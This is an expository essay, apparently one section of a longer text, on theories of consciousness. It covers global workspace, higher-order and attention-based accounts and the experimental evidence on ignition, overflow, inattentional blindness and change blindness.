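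Brain recordings fit the idea of a sudden threshold fairly well. When people report seeing a stimulus on some trials but not on others, brain activity on the two kinds of trial typically diverges about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. In a study by van Vugt and colleagues, which Mashour and colleagues discuss, monkeys looked towards a faint spot if they saw it and towards a fixed location if they did not. Spots that the monkeys missed could still produce strong activity in early visual areas, but only spots that they reported produced strong, sustained activity in the frontal cortex. The same frontal activity appeared when there was no spot but the monkeys responded as if there had been one.

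Mashour and colleagues infer that the threshold for ignition is the criterion of signal detection theory. On this view, the cautious observer who says yes to only 16% of flashes does not experience the others. But people say yes more often if an experimenter pays them for hits, and it would be odd if payment made them experience more flashes. Workspace theorists could reply that payment brings the brain closer to ignition. They could point out that the monkeys gave more false alarms when their neurons were firing faster before the trial. Or they could say that part of the criterion applies after ignition, but then the criterion is not the same as the ignition threshold.

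There is also some evidence against ignition as Dehaene and his colleagues describe it. The Cogitate consortium, which tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, mostly failed to find the burst of ignition that workspace theorists had predicted would occur when a picture disappears.

### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious

In 2006, Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues used the model to sort stimuli into three classes, based on how strong the signal is and whether attention amplifies it.

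| | Attention is elsewhere | Attention is on the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak signal** | Subliminal: the activity soon fades | Subliminal: attention can strengthen the activity and its effects, but there is no ignition |
| **Strong signal** | Preconscious: the signal could ignite the workspace but has not done so | Conscious |

The hidden numbers were subliminal, since people could not see them even when they looked hard at the right place. The smell of toast is preconscious while the novel holds your attention. Workspace theorists give the same explanation for inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task fail to report something in plain view.

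The boundary between subliminal and preconscious stimuli is not perfectly sharp. Mashour and colleagues cite experiments in which a cue drew attention back to a flash up to 900 milliseconds after it, and people then reported seeing flashes they would otherwise have missed. The flashes were weak, which suggests they were subliminal, but attention could still bring them to awareness, which suggests they were preconscious.

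### The three sets and Block's distinction

Dehaene and Naccache had earlier divided information in the brain, rather than stimuli, into the three sets that Lamme also uses: information that can never reach the workspace, information that could reach it with attention, and information that is already there. Information belongs to the first set if no neurons actively represent it or if the neurons that do lack two-way connections with the workspace. For example, you can hear where a sound comes from partly because it reaches one ear slightly before the other. The brain encodes this delay in the lengths of nerve connections, so you are aware of the direction but never of the delay.

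A hidden number does not clearly belong to any of these sets. The processors that respond to it are connected to the workspace, but the signal is too weak to reach it.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that these sets of information may be enough to capture the intuitions behind Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Access consciousness corresponds to what the workspace is broadcasting now. The impression of a richer phenomenal consciousness comes from the much larger amount of information that attention could bring into the workspace. In Sperling's experiment, people feel that they see all the letters because they could attend to any of them. A common comparison is with a fridge light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

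*Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* relates these sets to Block's terms, in which information waiting to enter the workspace is broadly accessible and information already in it is narrowly accessible. So the two sides agree fairly closely about how the brain sorts its information, but disagree about whether people experience the waiting information. The fridge light analogy explains how people could believe they see every letter even if they don't. But they would also believe this if they did see every letter, so the analogy isn't evidence that they don't.

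### Does the theory explain experience or only access?

Some supporters of the theory, including Baars, make the stronger claim that to experience a content is for it to be globally available. Dehaene and Naccache write that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state", though they allow in a footnote that the everyday idea of consciousness may split into several scientific ones. By 2014, Dehaene called Block's distinction "highly misleading" and warned that it leads towards dualism.

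Lionel Naccache has criticised the distinction most fully. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* refers to five problems he raised for it in 2018. He proposes instead that access alone can account for experience. He also argues that people interpret what is in the workspace and form beliefs about it before they report it. If so, someone who sincerely says that she saw every letter may be expressing a belief that goes beyond her experience.

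This gives workspace theorists a reason to discount reports of rich experience, but they also rely on reports to identify ignition. Dehaene and Naccache, like Block, treat reports as fallible evidence, but this does not settle which reports to discount.

The weaker claim is that global workspace theory explains access but leaves open what experience is. Block accepts the theory on these terms. So does La Manna (2017), who treats the workspace as a well-supported model of access in *The Functional Role of Phenomenal Consciousness* and then asks what experience contributes to the mind. Pae (2025) argues in *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* that the theory was always a theory of access and that its supporters tend to conflate access with experience.

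It is less clear whether Mashour and colleagues accept the stronger claim. They quote it with apparent sympathy, but say that in their review "consciousness" will mean conscious access. They also say that Victor Lamme's proposal, on which local feedback is enough for experience, will remain untested until someone can produce experience without access. That is fair, but the methodological puzzle affects the stronger claim too, since ignition would accompany reports of seeing whether it was the basis of experience or only of access. The main argument for the stronger claim is simplicity. If access explains everything that people say and do about their experiences, we may not need to suppose that experience is anything more. Block thinks we do, because he counts experience itself among the things a theory must explain.

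### Working memory and step-by-step reasoning

The workspace and working memory can each hold only a little at a time, and both seem to depend on neural activity sustained by long-distance loops. But the workspace makes a content available to many systems, while working memory keeps it for later use.

The workspace and working memory may also differ in capacity. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes conscious experience, on this theory, as carrying a small number of items at any moment. That could match the usual estimate of about four items in working memory. But if only one coalition can ignite at a time, the workspace may correspond to the narrower focus of attention that many models place inside working memory. Block's mesh argument treats the limit on working memory as the limit on the workspace. If the workspace holds less, then on the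 stronger claim people experience only the part of working memory they are focusing on.

Dehaene and Naccache think that information usually has to be conscious to remain active for long. In one of their examples, a visual illusion makes two objects of the same size look different. People who reach for one straight away open their fingers to about the right width. If they have to wait, the illusion affects their grip, apparently because the accurate but unconscious information about size has faded. Researchers have since found traces of unseen stimuli that last several seconds. Mashour and colleagues reply that these traces are slowly decaying waves of activity with no sudden ignition.

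Step-by-step reasoning needs the workspace because one process has to use the result of another in an order the brain has not practised. To multiply 32 by 47, you work out 2 × 7, keep the result, and go on to the next step. You are conscious of the goal and the main steps, but not of how you know that 2 × 7 is 14, because a specialised process retrieves the answer.

It follows that an unseen stimulus should be able to be processed along a pathway that someone has consciously prepared, as the hidden numbers were, but should not determine which pathway is used. Merikle, Joordens and Stolz showed people the word RED or GREEN, then asked them whether a string of characters was red or green. The word named the wrong colour on 75% of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the other colour, and became faster when word and colour did not match. If a mask hid the word, people were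 faster when the two matched, as they ordinarily are.

Dehaene and Naccache also predicted that an instruction people do not consciously see could not make them switch from one task to another. This prediction was probably too strong. In 2007, Lau and Passingham found that a masked cue for the wrong task made people perform worse and shifted their brain activity towards that task. The cue did not make them switch completely, so a weaker version of the prediction could still be true.

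### A control-theoretic version

Most accounts of the workspace don't provide a test for whether a given part of a network is one. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers such a test. Call the candidate part S and the rest of the network R. In the simplest version,

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C z(t)

Here z is the state of S, u is the activity that reaches S from R, and y is the effect of S on R. The matrix B describes how R drives S, A describes how activity develops inside S, and C describes how S acts on R.

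A state of S is reachable if activity in R can bring it about, and observable if it makes a difference to R. S could have many reachable states and many observable ones and still fail as a workspace, if they are not the same states. Kanai therefore splits the strength with which S passes activity from R back to R into two factors:

Q = capacity × alignment

Capacity is the strength that S would have if its reachable and observable states matched as well as possible. Alignment is the fraction of its capacity that S achieves, from 0 to 1.

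Suppose that S has two patterns of activity, neither of which affects the other. R can drive only the first pattern, with strength 1, and only the second acts back on R, also with strength 1. The capacity is 1, but the alignment is 0 because signals that enter S don't get back to R, so Q is 0. In a simulated network, Kanai compared a workspace with a decoy made by combining two nodes that mainly receive and two that mainly broadcast. The decoy had three-quarters of the workspace's capacity (2.78 against 3.70), but its alignment was 0.15, against 0.98, so its Q was 0.40, against 3.62.

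This gives a formal description of a content that reaches the workspace without being expressed. Activity from the senses puts S into a specific state, but that state barely affects memory, evaluation or action. Kanai distinguishes this from Lamme's possibility, in which the content stays in local sensory circuits and never reaches S. The person would report nothing in either case. On this approach, ignition might be a sudden rise in alignment that lets S use capacity it already had.

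The equations do not determine whether the unexpressed state is an experience, and Kanai says that another theory or measurement would have to establish that. Someone who identifies experience with broadcast would say that it is not, and might add that the content never entered the workspace. The formulation is more useful for telling the two kinds of failure apart in brain recordings. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as S and which outputs to include, such as eye movements and bodily reactions as well as speech. Otherwise they could redraw the boundary afterwards to show either that access occurred or that it did not.

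Recordings from four macaques suggest that Q alone is not a good measure of experience. In candidate workspaces of four recording sites, Q roughly doubled and alignment fell by about 9% under deep anaesthesia, when the animals were presumably unconscious. Kanai leaves open which of the quantities matter for conscious access.

### Prinz: availability to working memory

The philosopher Jesse Prinz also ties experience to availability, specifically to working memory. On a common view, the visual system first represents local features such as edges, then surfaces and shapes as they look from where you are standing, and then categories that do not depend on your viewpoint. Prinz thinks that experience matches the intermediate level, since you see a chair from a certain angle rather than a collection of edges or a chair in general. But intermediate-level representations can be unconscious, so experience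 must require something more, which Prinz thinks is attention.

De Brigard and Prinz (2010), in *Attention and consciousness*, start from what people do when asked to attend, such as tracking an object or keeping watch over a scene, so that their definition of attention doesn't settle in advance how it relates to consciousness. They propose that in each case perceptual information becomes available to working memory. They speculate that attention excites inhibitory neurons, which make the neurons that encode the stimulus fire in synchrony, and that synchronised signals can travel forward to the areas responsible for working memory.

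On this view, availability is enough for experience, even without storage in working memory. You can experience something without noticing what it is, and De Brigard and Prinz think working memory encodes it only when you notice. When an array of shapes flashes up, attention may spread thinly over all the shapes and make them available, but most of the traces fade before working memory can store them. Prinz can therefore agree with Block that people experience more than they store, while denying that experience is independent of access.

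"Available" might seem to mean only that working memory would store the item under certain conditions, and Tyler Burge objected that such a conditional fact cannot be part of a present experience. Prinz can reply that the proposed mechanism, synchronised firing, is happening now. But suppose that damage to the frontal lobes left the visual neurons firing in synchrony with no working memory for the signals to reach. If the person would still have the experience, it seems to consist in the activity in the visual cortex, and Prinz's view is close to Block's. If not, the experience also depends on the connection to working memory, and Burge's objection applies again.

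De Brigard and Prinz claim that attention and experience always go together, but they say their evidence cannot show whether attention is part of experience or only causes it. Their hypothesis, as they state it, could therefore be true even if experience does not consist in availability.

### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a simplified model of the body to help control movement. The model leaves out neurons and signals, and represents attending to an apple as something like a mental grasp of it. When people draw on this model in thought and speech, they conclude that they have an inner awareness with no physical properties. This would explain why people believe and say that they have experiences, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a theory should also explain the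 experiences themselves.

### Could there be broadcast without experience?

Block imagines a superblindsighter who has access to an X on his blind side but no visual experience of it. If such a person is possible, availability to cognition does not seem to be enough for experience.

Workspace theorists can reply that the superblindsighter's workspace broadcasts the thought that there is an X, but not the visual detail. He has no information about the X's shade, thickness or exact position, so his lack of visual experience of it is not surprising. To avoid this reply, the objector has to imagine someone whose workspace broadcasts every visual detail that ours does but who still has no visual experience. It is much less clear that we can imagine this, or that doing so would prove anything, since we can perhaps imagine water that is not H2O even though water is H2O.

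The comparison with water helps only if we have a good reason to accept that experience is broadcast. The fact that water is H2O explains why it boils and freezes as it does. Broadcast explains why people can report and reason about what they smell, but critics say it doesn't explain why the smell feels like anything. Dehaene and Naccache predict that problems of this sort will dissolve once there is a satisfactory theory, and they may be right.

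A more practical objection is that the theory does not specify how global the broadcast has to be. *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* illustrates the problem with people who drive for a short distance and report not experiencing it. Workspace theorists have a good answer to this example. Driving becomes automatic with practice, so specialised pathways can do it while the workspace is busy with something else. Alternatively, the driver may have experienced the road and forgotten it.

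Workspace theorists have not said in general which systems a content must reach to be conscious, or how many. It does not have to reach every system that normally receives it, since people with profound amnesia, global aphasia or frontal lobe damage are still conscious. The small simulated network also ignites, but nobody thinks it has experiences. Workspace theorists can reply that its workspace has no memory, evaluation or reasoning to broadcast to. The threshold for ignition does not settle which systems are required, since it concerns how a signal enters the workspace and not which systems receive it afterwards.

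## The view that experience requires awareness of one's own states: higher-order theories

Workspace theorists can explain why an absent-minded driver reports no experience of the road. In the 1960s the philosopher David Armstrong explained this differently. The driver must have been seeing the road, or he would have crashed, but he was not aware that he was seeing it.

This is an early example of a higher-order theory. A first-order state represents something in the world, such as the road, and a higher-order state represents one of a person's own mental states, such as seeing the road. Higher-order theorists think that people have experiences only when they have suitable higher-order states. On this view, experience depends on a sort of cognitive access to one's own state, which is different from using the content of that state to reason or speak.

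### The awareness principle

The argument starts from what David Rosenthal calls the transitivity principle, that a mental state is not conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it.

1. Many kinds of mental state can occur unconsciously. The patient D.F., who has damage to both temporal lobes, does no better than chance at saying which way a slot is turned, but she can post a letter through it almost as well as anyone.
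2. A state that someone is in no way aware of being in is not conscious.
3. So a conscious state differs from an unconscious one at least partly in that the person is aware of being in it.
4. To be aware of something is to represent it, for example by perceiving it or thinking about it.
5. So a state is conscious only if the person represents herself as being in it.

Most higher-order theorists add that the right kind of representation is also enough to make the state conscious.

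The principle can look circular, because "aware" often just means "conscious". Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, reply by distinguishing a person's being conscious *of* something from a mental state's being conscious. A person can represent a masked word, and respond faster because of it, without consciously seeing it. Her awareness of her own states can likewise be an unconscious representation. The higher-order state therefore doesn't need a further state directed at it, which also prevents a regress. When it does have one, the person is introspecting.

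The principle needs two qualifications. The awareness must seem direct, because if a friend you trust tells you that you are jealous, you become aware of your jealousy but may still not feel it. You must also be aware of *yourself* as being in the state, because sensing someone else's jealousy would not make it conscious.

First-order theorists rarely deny that people are in some way aware of their conscious states. They mostly disagree with step 4, as Block does with his same-order and deflationary accounts. In *Cognitive Access*, a 2011 blog post, the philosopher Richard Brown objects that the deflationary account, on which we are trivially aware of any experience we have, applies to too many states. A person also "has" the states of the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, and nobody thinks those are experiences. Block replied that intuitions about how experience relates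 to the self are too obscure to be strong evidence. Brown's objection shows that trivial awareness cannot distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones, but Block doesn't need it to, since he thinks a biological difference distinguishes them.

One might also accept the principle for some kind of consciousness but deny that it applies to experience. Defenders answer with Thomas Nagel's phrase that there is something it is like *for* a creature to have conscious states. They think the best explanation of the "for" is that the creature is aware of its states. Daniel Stoljar instead reads Nagel as saying that a state is phenomenally conscious if it is in the nature of the state that the person feels some way by being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood, so this definition would count unconscious states as conscious unless we add that the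 person is aware of how she feels. But the anxiety may only *cause* the change in mood, and Stoljar's definition concerns a state's nature, not its effects, so their example doesn't force him to mention awareness. The principle may still be true, but it is not as neutral a starting point as they suggest.

### Rosenthal: a thought about one's own state

On Rosenthal's theory, a person consciously sees red when she also has a thought, at roughly the same time, that she is seeing red. This thought is a separate state, is usually unconscious, and does not seem to her to come from inference.

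Armstrong and William Lycan compared the higher-order state to a perception, as though an inner sense scanned the mind. Rosenthal takes it to be a thought instead, because there is no organ of inner sense and the supposed inner perceptions have no colours or tastes of their own. Lycan replied that we can experience far more shades than we have concepts for. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that comparative concepts such as "lighter than" let people think about a very wide range of colours. Lycan has since given up the inner-sense theory.

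*Consciousness and its function* (Rosenthal, 2008) argues for a higher-order theory partly from reports. When you say "I see red", you express a thought that you see red, which is the kind of thought the theory requires. If conscious states come with such thoughts, that would explain why people can report their conscious states and not their unconscious ones. But the same would be true if a conscious state merely made such a thought easy to form when someone asks.

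Block objects that a thought about a teacup does not make the teacup conscious. Higher-order theorists reply that the relevant thought has the form "I am in this state", and a teacup is not a state that anyone can be in. Critics answer that you can think that you are metabolising bilirubin, and this state of your liver doesn't become conscious either. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that we are not built to have thoughts about such states in a way that seems direct. This plausibly explains which states can become conscious, but not why being the object of a thought should make any state feel like something.

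Peter Carruthers worried that the theory requires too many thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to experience trees, cars, roofs and sky all at once, and would need either a great many higher-order thoughts or a few very complicated ones. He proposed that a perception need only be *available* to higher-order thought to be conscious. Rosenthal objects that being disposed to think about something does not make you aware of it. For example, you may not have been aware of the feeling in your left foot a minute ago, even though you could have attended to it. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories, although he still thinks his version was better than Rosenthal's. Higher-order theorists can also answer his original worry by replying that people experience less detail than they suppose, and so need fewer thoughts.

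### Brown and Lau: two other versions

On Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order thought makes the first-order perception conscious. Brown, in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that the experience is the higher-order representation itself. HOROR stands for "higher-order representation of a representation". On this view, if you represent yourself as seeing red, you have an experience of seeing red, whatever is happening in your visual system. The first-order state mostly explains what you can do, such as picking out ripe tomatoes.

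Brown therefore separates two properties. A state is "state-conscious" if a suitable higher-order state represents it, and "phenomenally conscious" if there is something it is like to be in it. When you see a tomato, your perception of red is normally state-conscious, but the phenomenally conscious state is your higher-order representation of it. So Brown doesn't have to explain how a thought could make a separate perception phenomenally conscious.

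Brown's view also puts some strain on the awareness principle. He says that the higher-order representation is the phenomenally conscious state, but you are usually not aware of that representation. He replies that experience *consists in* being aware of oneself as being in various states, and that the principle, properly understood, requires no more than this. Rosenthal thinks that Brown has confused being conscious with a necessary condition for being conscious, and that the conscious state is the perception of red. Brown's reading gives up the most natural understanding of the principle, which was a large part of the reason for believing it.

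The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau gives the higher-order mechanism a smaller role. Activity in sensory areas can be noise, so the brain has to distinguish it from activity caused by the world. According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Lau proposes that a "perceptual reality monitoring" mechanism in the prefrontal cortex does this, and that a first-order state becomes an experience if the mechanism classes the activity as a real perception.

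| | What the higher-order state does | Which state is conscious | Where the detail of the experience comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosenthal** | Represents the person as being in a first-order state | The first-order state | How the thought describes that state |
| **Brown** | Represents the person in the same way, and is itself the experience | The higher-order state | The content of the higher-order state |
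| **Lau** | Judges whether sensory activity is a perception or noise | The first-order state | Mostly the sensory activity |

In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming illustrates the difference with an apple. On a "rich" theory, the higher-order state has to represent the apple's redness and roundness again. On a "sparse" theory, the visual system represents those properties, and the higher-order state only marks the representation as strong and reliable. Brown's theory is rich and Lau's is sparse, so Lau mostly avoids Carruthers's worry about the view from the tower.

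It is less clear that Lau's mechanism makes *people* aware of their states. A smoke alarm with a good filter can distinguish smoke from steam without being aware of its own sensor. Lau can say that his theory should be judged by experiments, including ones that compare people who perform equally well but differ in awareness, and ones that stimulate the prefrontal cortex. But then the awareness principle gives the theory much less support.

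### What these theories require of attention, memory and reasoning

Attention can help bring about a higher-order state, but the theory does not require it. Someone might be dimly aware of seeing a grove of trees at the edge of her vision without attending to it or being able to make out any one tree. Introspection, in which she deliberately considers her own experience, does require attention, but higher-order theorists say it is a further step.

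On higher-order theories, a person can experience an item that is not in working memory, as long as she represents herself as perceiving it. But the higher-order state itself may depend on working memory. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who holds a version of the theory, thinks that higher-order consciousness depends on sustained activity in a mental model in working memory, according to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book of that name. If so, the limits on working memory could still restrict what people experience by restricting how much the model can hold.

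Reasoning can use states that are not conscious. Rosenthal, who leaves perception aside, argues that making a thought, desire or intention conscious adds little to its usefulness. His main argument is that whether a train of thought is rational depends on how the contents of the thoughts are related. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry make it rational to take an umbrella, and they tend to cause you to take one because of what they are about. They have these contents whether or not they are conscious, so they can do both unconsciously.

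Solutions to problems sometimes simply occur to us, which suggests we have been thinking unconsciously. Rosenthal also relies on experiments by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which people seemed to make better complicated consumer choices when they did not deliberate consciously. This is weak support, because later attempts to replicate the effect have mostly failed. Rosenthal's main argument doesn't depend on these experiments, but it shows only that unconscious reasoning is possible. Conscious reasoning could still be more reliable or more flexible.

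Edmund Rolls argues that you need thoughts about each step in a long chain of reasoning to find the faulty one. Rosenthal replies that a false step will usually clash with something else you believe, and the clash can lead you to correct it without any thought about your thoughts. This seems right for errors that produce a clash, but less convincing for an invalid step whose conclusion fits everything else you believe.

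Rosenthal accepts that people do arithmetic better consciously, but thinks this is because they learned the rules by applying them in words. He thinks putting a thought into words also makes it conscious, because anyone who says "it's raining" could as easily have said "I think it's raining". So, on his view, the use of words explains both the better performance and the consciousness.

Another of Rosenthal's examples seems to count against him. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed people a word such as "reason", then the stem "rea–", and asked them to complete it with any *other* word. People who had consciously seen the word mostly managed this, while people who had seen it only subliminally tended to write "reason". Rosenthal explains that the intention to follow the instructions interacts mainly with higher-order thoughts about having seen a word. But then those thoughts are useful, because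 they let people act on the fact that they have seen something. Rosenthal could say that this concerns the consciousness of perceptions, which is outside his argument. *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) defends a function for conscious thinking as well.

If consciousness is of so little use, we need another explanation of why some thoughts are conscious. Rosenthal thinks consciousness is a by-product of language. Our ancestors came to explain what people said by supposing that they had thoughts, and then explained their own speech the same way. Their thoughts became conscious when, with practice, this became so automatic that their awareness of those thoughts no longer seemed to rest on inference.

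### Brown's reply to overflow

Brown (2014) replies in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* that even if Block is right that people experience more than working memory can hold, this would not refute higher-order theories, because they do not say that an item has to be in working memory for someone to experience it.

In some of the experiments at issue, by Ilja Sligte, Victor Lamme and a colleague, people see a ring of rectangles and later say whether one of them has turned. They do well if a cue points to the right place after the ring disappears, even several seconds later. Brown considers two interpretations. If people experienced every rectangle in detail, their higher-order representations were equally detailed and held more than working memory does. If they experienced only some rectangles, or a ring of rectangles in general, their higher-order representations were partial or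 general. In both cases, the first-order states could hold the same information about every rectangle.

He compares this to seeing a cardboard box through a dirty window without being able to make out the writing on it. Similarly, you can be aware of seeing a rectangle without being aware of seeing its exact tilt, so the state is conscious but some of the information in it is not.

Block argued that if people did not experience the rectangles, they must have relied on a large-capacity unconscious memory, and that the evidence for such a memory is poor. In a study by Soto and colleagues, people could compare a nearly invisible striped pattern with a visible one up to five seconds later, but they did much worse than people do with the rectangles, although the task was easier. Brown replies that the patterns in that study were masked, so people were not aware of seeing them at all, whereas the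 rectangles were in plain view. Evidence about how long wholly unconscious states last therefore does not show how long the unnoticed details of a conscious state last.

This is a good answer to the charge that overflow refutes higher-order theories, but it gives us no reason to believe them, because Brown can accept either result. The rich interpretation also brings back the problem of the view from the tower, since some cognitive system, as well as the visual system, would have to represent all the rectangles. Brown suggests better tests. If higher-order theories are right, interfering with the higher-order areas should change what people experience without changing first-order processing, and in extreme cases people should have experiences without any first-order sensory activity.

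### Mistaken and missing states

If the higher-order state is separate from the first-order state, it could misrepresent that state. Suppose you have the higher-order thought that you are seeing green, but your visual system registers red, or no colour at all. Rosenthal and Brown both say that you would experience green in either case.

The second case seems to lead to a contradiction, because the theory implies that there is something it is like for you to be in a state of seeing green when you are not in that state. Partly because of this argument, Farrell (2017) concludes in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* that higher-order theories fail as accounts of what experience is like. Berger and Brown reply in *Conceptualizing Consciousness* that consciousness concerns how your mental life appears to you, and that a state can appear to be there when it is not.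 They say such objections wrongly assume that consciousness is a feature of mental states that actually exist. This removes the contradiction, but Rosenthal's theory began as an account of what makes a first-order state conscious. If there can be an experience with no such state, Brown's version seems more consistent.

Rosenthal thinks such cases may really happen. Some dental patients feel pain when the dentist drills, although the relevant nerve is dead. Rosenthal suggests that fear and the vibration of the drill make them think they are in pain. When the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, point out that the patients may instead be vividly imagining pain, or that expecting pain may produce a real first-order pain, just as expecting relief can reduce pain.

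Block's version of the objection is about why pain matters. Pain is awful and hard to ignore, and it would be strange if merely thinking you were in pain had the same effects. Higher-order theorists answer that it would *seem* just as awful to you. But the thought would also have to make you pull your hand away and dread it happening again, and it isn't obvious why a thought would do that without any pain.

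Another reply is that a theorist could add a clause saying that mistaken and missing states never occur. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, critics have not explained why a theory should rule them out without such a clause. However, the same entry cites these mismatches as evidence for higher-order theories. In change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in a picture, and their awareness may still present the old feature when their visual system has registered the new one. A theorist who adds the clause therefore cannot rely on this evidence. The evidence is also open to dispute because, as Fred Dretske pointed out, you can see the one spot that makes two pictures different without noticing that it does. People with change blindness may likewise experience the new feature and fail to notice that it is new.

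Rocco Gennaro avoids the problem by requiring both a higher-order thought and its target state, so a higher-order thought without a target produces no experience. His view is closer to the awareness principle, but it doesn't by itself settle what people experience when both states exist and don't match.

The ETHOS project, which began in 2024, plans to use hypnosis to make a red apple look green, in order to test whether higher-order states can misrepresent first-order ones. If people reported green while their visual areas still represented red, this would support Rosenthal and Brown. If the visual areas changed too, a first-order theorist could explain the result equally well.

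### Infants and animals

To think "I am seeing green", one presumably needs some concept of seeing. Newborn babies probably don't have one, and researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such. Rosenthal's theory therefore seems to imply that babies and most animals experience nothing, not even pain.

Carruthers once suggested that we could explain away our confidence that animals have experiences. When we imagine being a bat, our own mental image is an experience, so we assume that the state we are imagining is one too. We may form the belief this way, but that gives us no reason to think it is false.

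Most higher-order theorists prefer to say that the necessary thoughts are simpler than critics assume. Gennaro once proposed that an animal might think only "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are experiences of red and green. But it is unclear what would make this a thought about experiences rather than colours. He later proposed that animals might use a simple concept of seeing. An animal could track where another's eyes are pointing without attributing any mental state to it, however, and concepts that do attribute one are harder to find in animals. Gennaro's evidence includes scrub jays that hide their food again if another bird watched them hide it. This suggests that jays grasp something of what others see, but it doesn't show that they think about their own seeing.

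Robert Van Gulick suggests that the higher-order representation can be implicit in how an experience affects other states and behaviour. This may make such a representation too easy to have. Any animal that drinks behaves in a way that implicitly represents its thirst, so almost every mental state of every creature might count as conscious.

Rosenthal thinks that animals' perceptions are often conscious, although their thoughts may not be. He holds that awareness of one's thoughts grew out of language, while awareness of one's perceptions can arise from dealing with perceptual error. This account is more plausible for an adult dog than for a newborn baby, who has had little chance to learn that its perceptions can be wrong.

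Higher-order theories face a further difficulty if higher-order states occur only in the prefrontal cortex, which is immature in babies and which many animals lack. Gennaro denies that they occur only there, and places them in other areas, including parts of the parietal and cingulate cortex. Lau's mechanism is prefrontal, but it needs no concept of seeing, so a creature could have something similar without being able to think about its mind. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019) also argues that higher-order states require much less of a creature than critics have assumed. The less they require, the easier it is to believe that a baby has them, but the less clear it is that having them amounts to being aware of one's own states. If it doesn't, the awareness principle gives us no reason to think that experience requires them.

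## Does experience require attention?

Suppose something is in plain sight while a person attends to something else. Workspace theorists and Prinz would say she does not experience it unless it captures her attention. Block and Lamme would say she may experience it without having access to it. Lamme and his colleagues have found signs of recurrent processing in people who say they noticed nothing, and Lamme takes such processing to be enough for experience. On higher-order theories, whether she experiences the thing depends on whether she represents herself as seeing it. Attention may make this more likely, but these theories are compatible with experience requiring attention or not.

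### Missing what is in plain sight

In the 1990s, Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people which arm of a cross was longer. After a few trials, an extra shape appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether people had noticed anything unusual. In some versions, more than 80% said no. Mack and Rock called this inattentional blindness.

People can miss things in longer displays too. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser found that people watching a ball game on film often missed a woman who walked through it with an umbrella. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris later used a woman in a gorilla suit. According to the experimenters' own account, Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness*, she stopped to face the camera, thumped her chest, and left after nine seconds on screen. Half the people counting passes by the team in white missed her.

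People may miss a gorilla at a ball game because they are attending to something else or because they don't expect it. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, tested these explanations by giving each observer 300 trials, half of which included an extra item. The observers had every reason to expect the items but still missed some while tracking other objects, so Rensink attributes inattentional blindness to lack of attention.

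A related effect is change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated a photograph with an altered version, separated by 80-millisecond blanks. People took an average of 10.9 seconds to find a large change in a part of the scene that other viewers hadn't mentioned when describing it, and 4.7 seconds if most viewers had mentioned that part. Without the blanks, they took only 0.9 seconds. A change normally produces a motion signal that draws attention to it, and the blanks mask that signal. People found the change quickly when a word named the right part of the scene, so the blanks had not made the pictures hard to see.

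Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only if they attend to the thing that changes, since each new picture overwrites whatever they are not attending to. But as Dretske's objection implies, people may experience both versions without noticing the difference, so change blindness supports the claim that experience requires attention less strongly than the gorilla experiment does.

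### Scenes and second tasks

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Rapid natural scene categorization in the near absence of attention* (Li, VanRullen and colleagues, 2002). People did a difficult task in the centre of a screen, deciding whether five rotated letters were all the same. They also had to say whether a photograph, shown off to the side for 27 milliseconds and then masked, contained an animal. They were right about the photograph about 76% of the time when that was their only task. They did not do significantly worse when they did both tasks, and their answers about the letters did not suffer either.

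Simpler stimuli gave the opposite result. When people had no other task, they could tell a T from an L at the side of the screen 74% of the time, and a disc with red on the right from its mirror image 78% of the time. When they also had to do the central letter task, their accuracy fell to 51% on both, about chance. So the central task used up the attention needed to tell the two-coloured discs apart, but people could still find an animal in a complicated scene.

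The participants probably did not do both tasks by switching attention quickly between them. Switching would have taken at least 80 milliseconds away from the letters, and their accuracy on the letters fell from 77% to 66% when the experimenters took away only 66 milliseconds. However, the main experiment had only five participants, two of whom were authors, and each had trained for more than ten hours, although the test photographs were new to them.

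Cohen, Alvarez and Nakayama (2011), in *Natural-Scene Perception Requires Attention*, argue that the letter task was too easy. They had people track moving discs, or follow digits in a stream of digits and letters. Some people failed to notice a scene that appeared in the background on the last trial. When people had to do two tasks at once, they perceived scenes less well, but only if the main task was hard enough. According to APS's *New Research From Psychological Science*, the harder the main task, the worse people did with the scenes.

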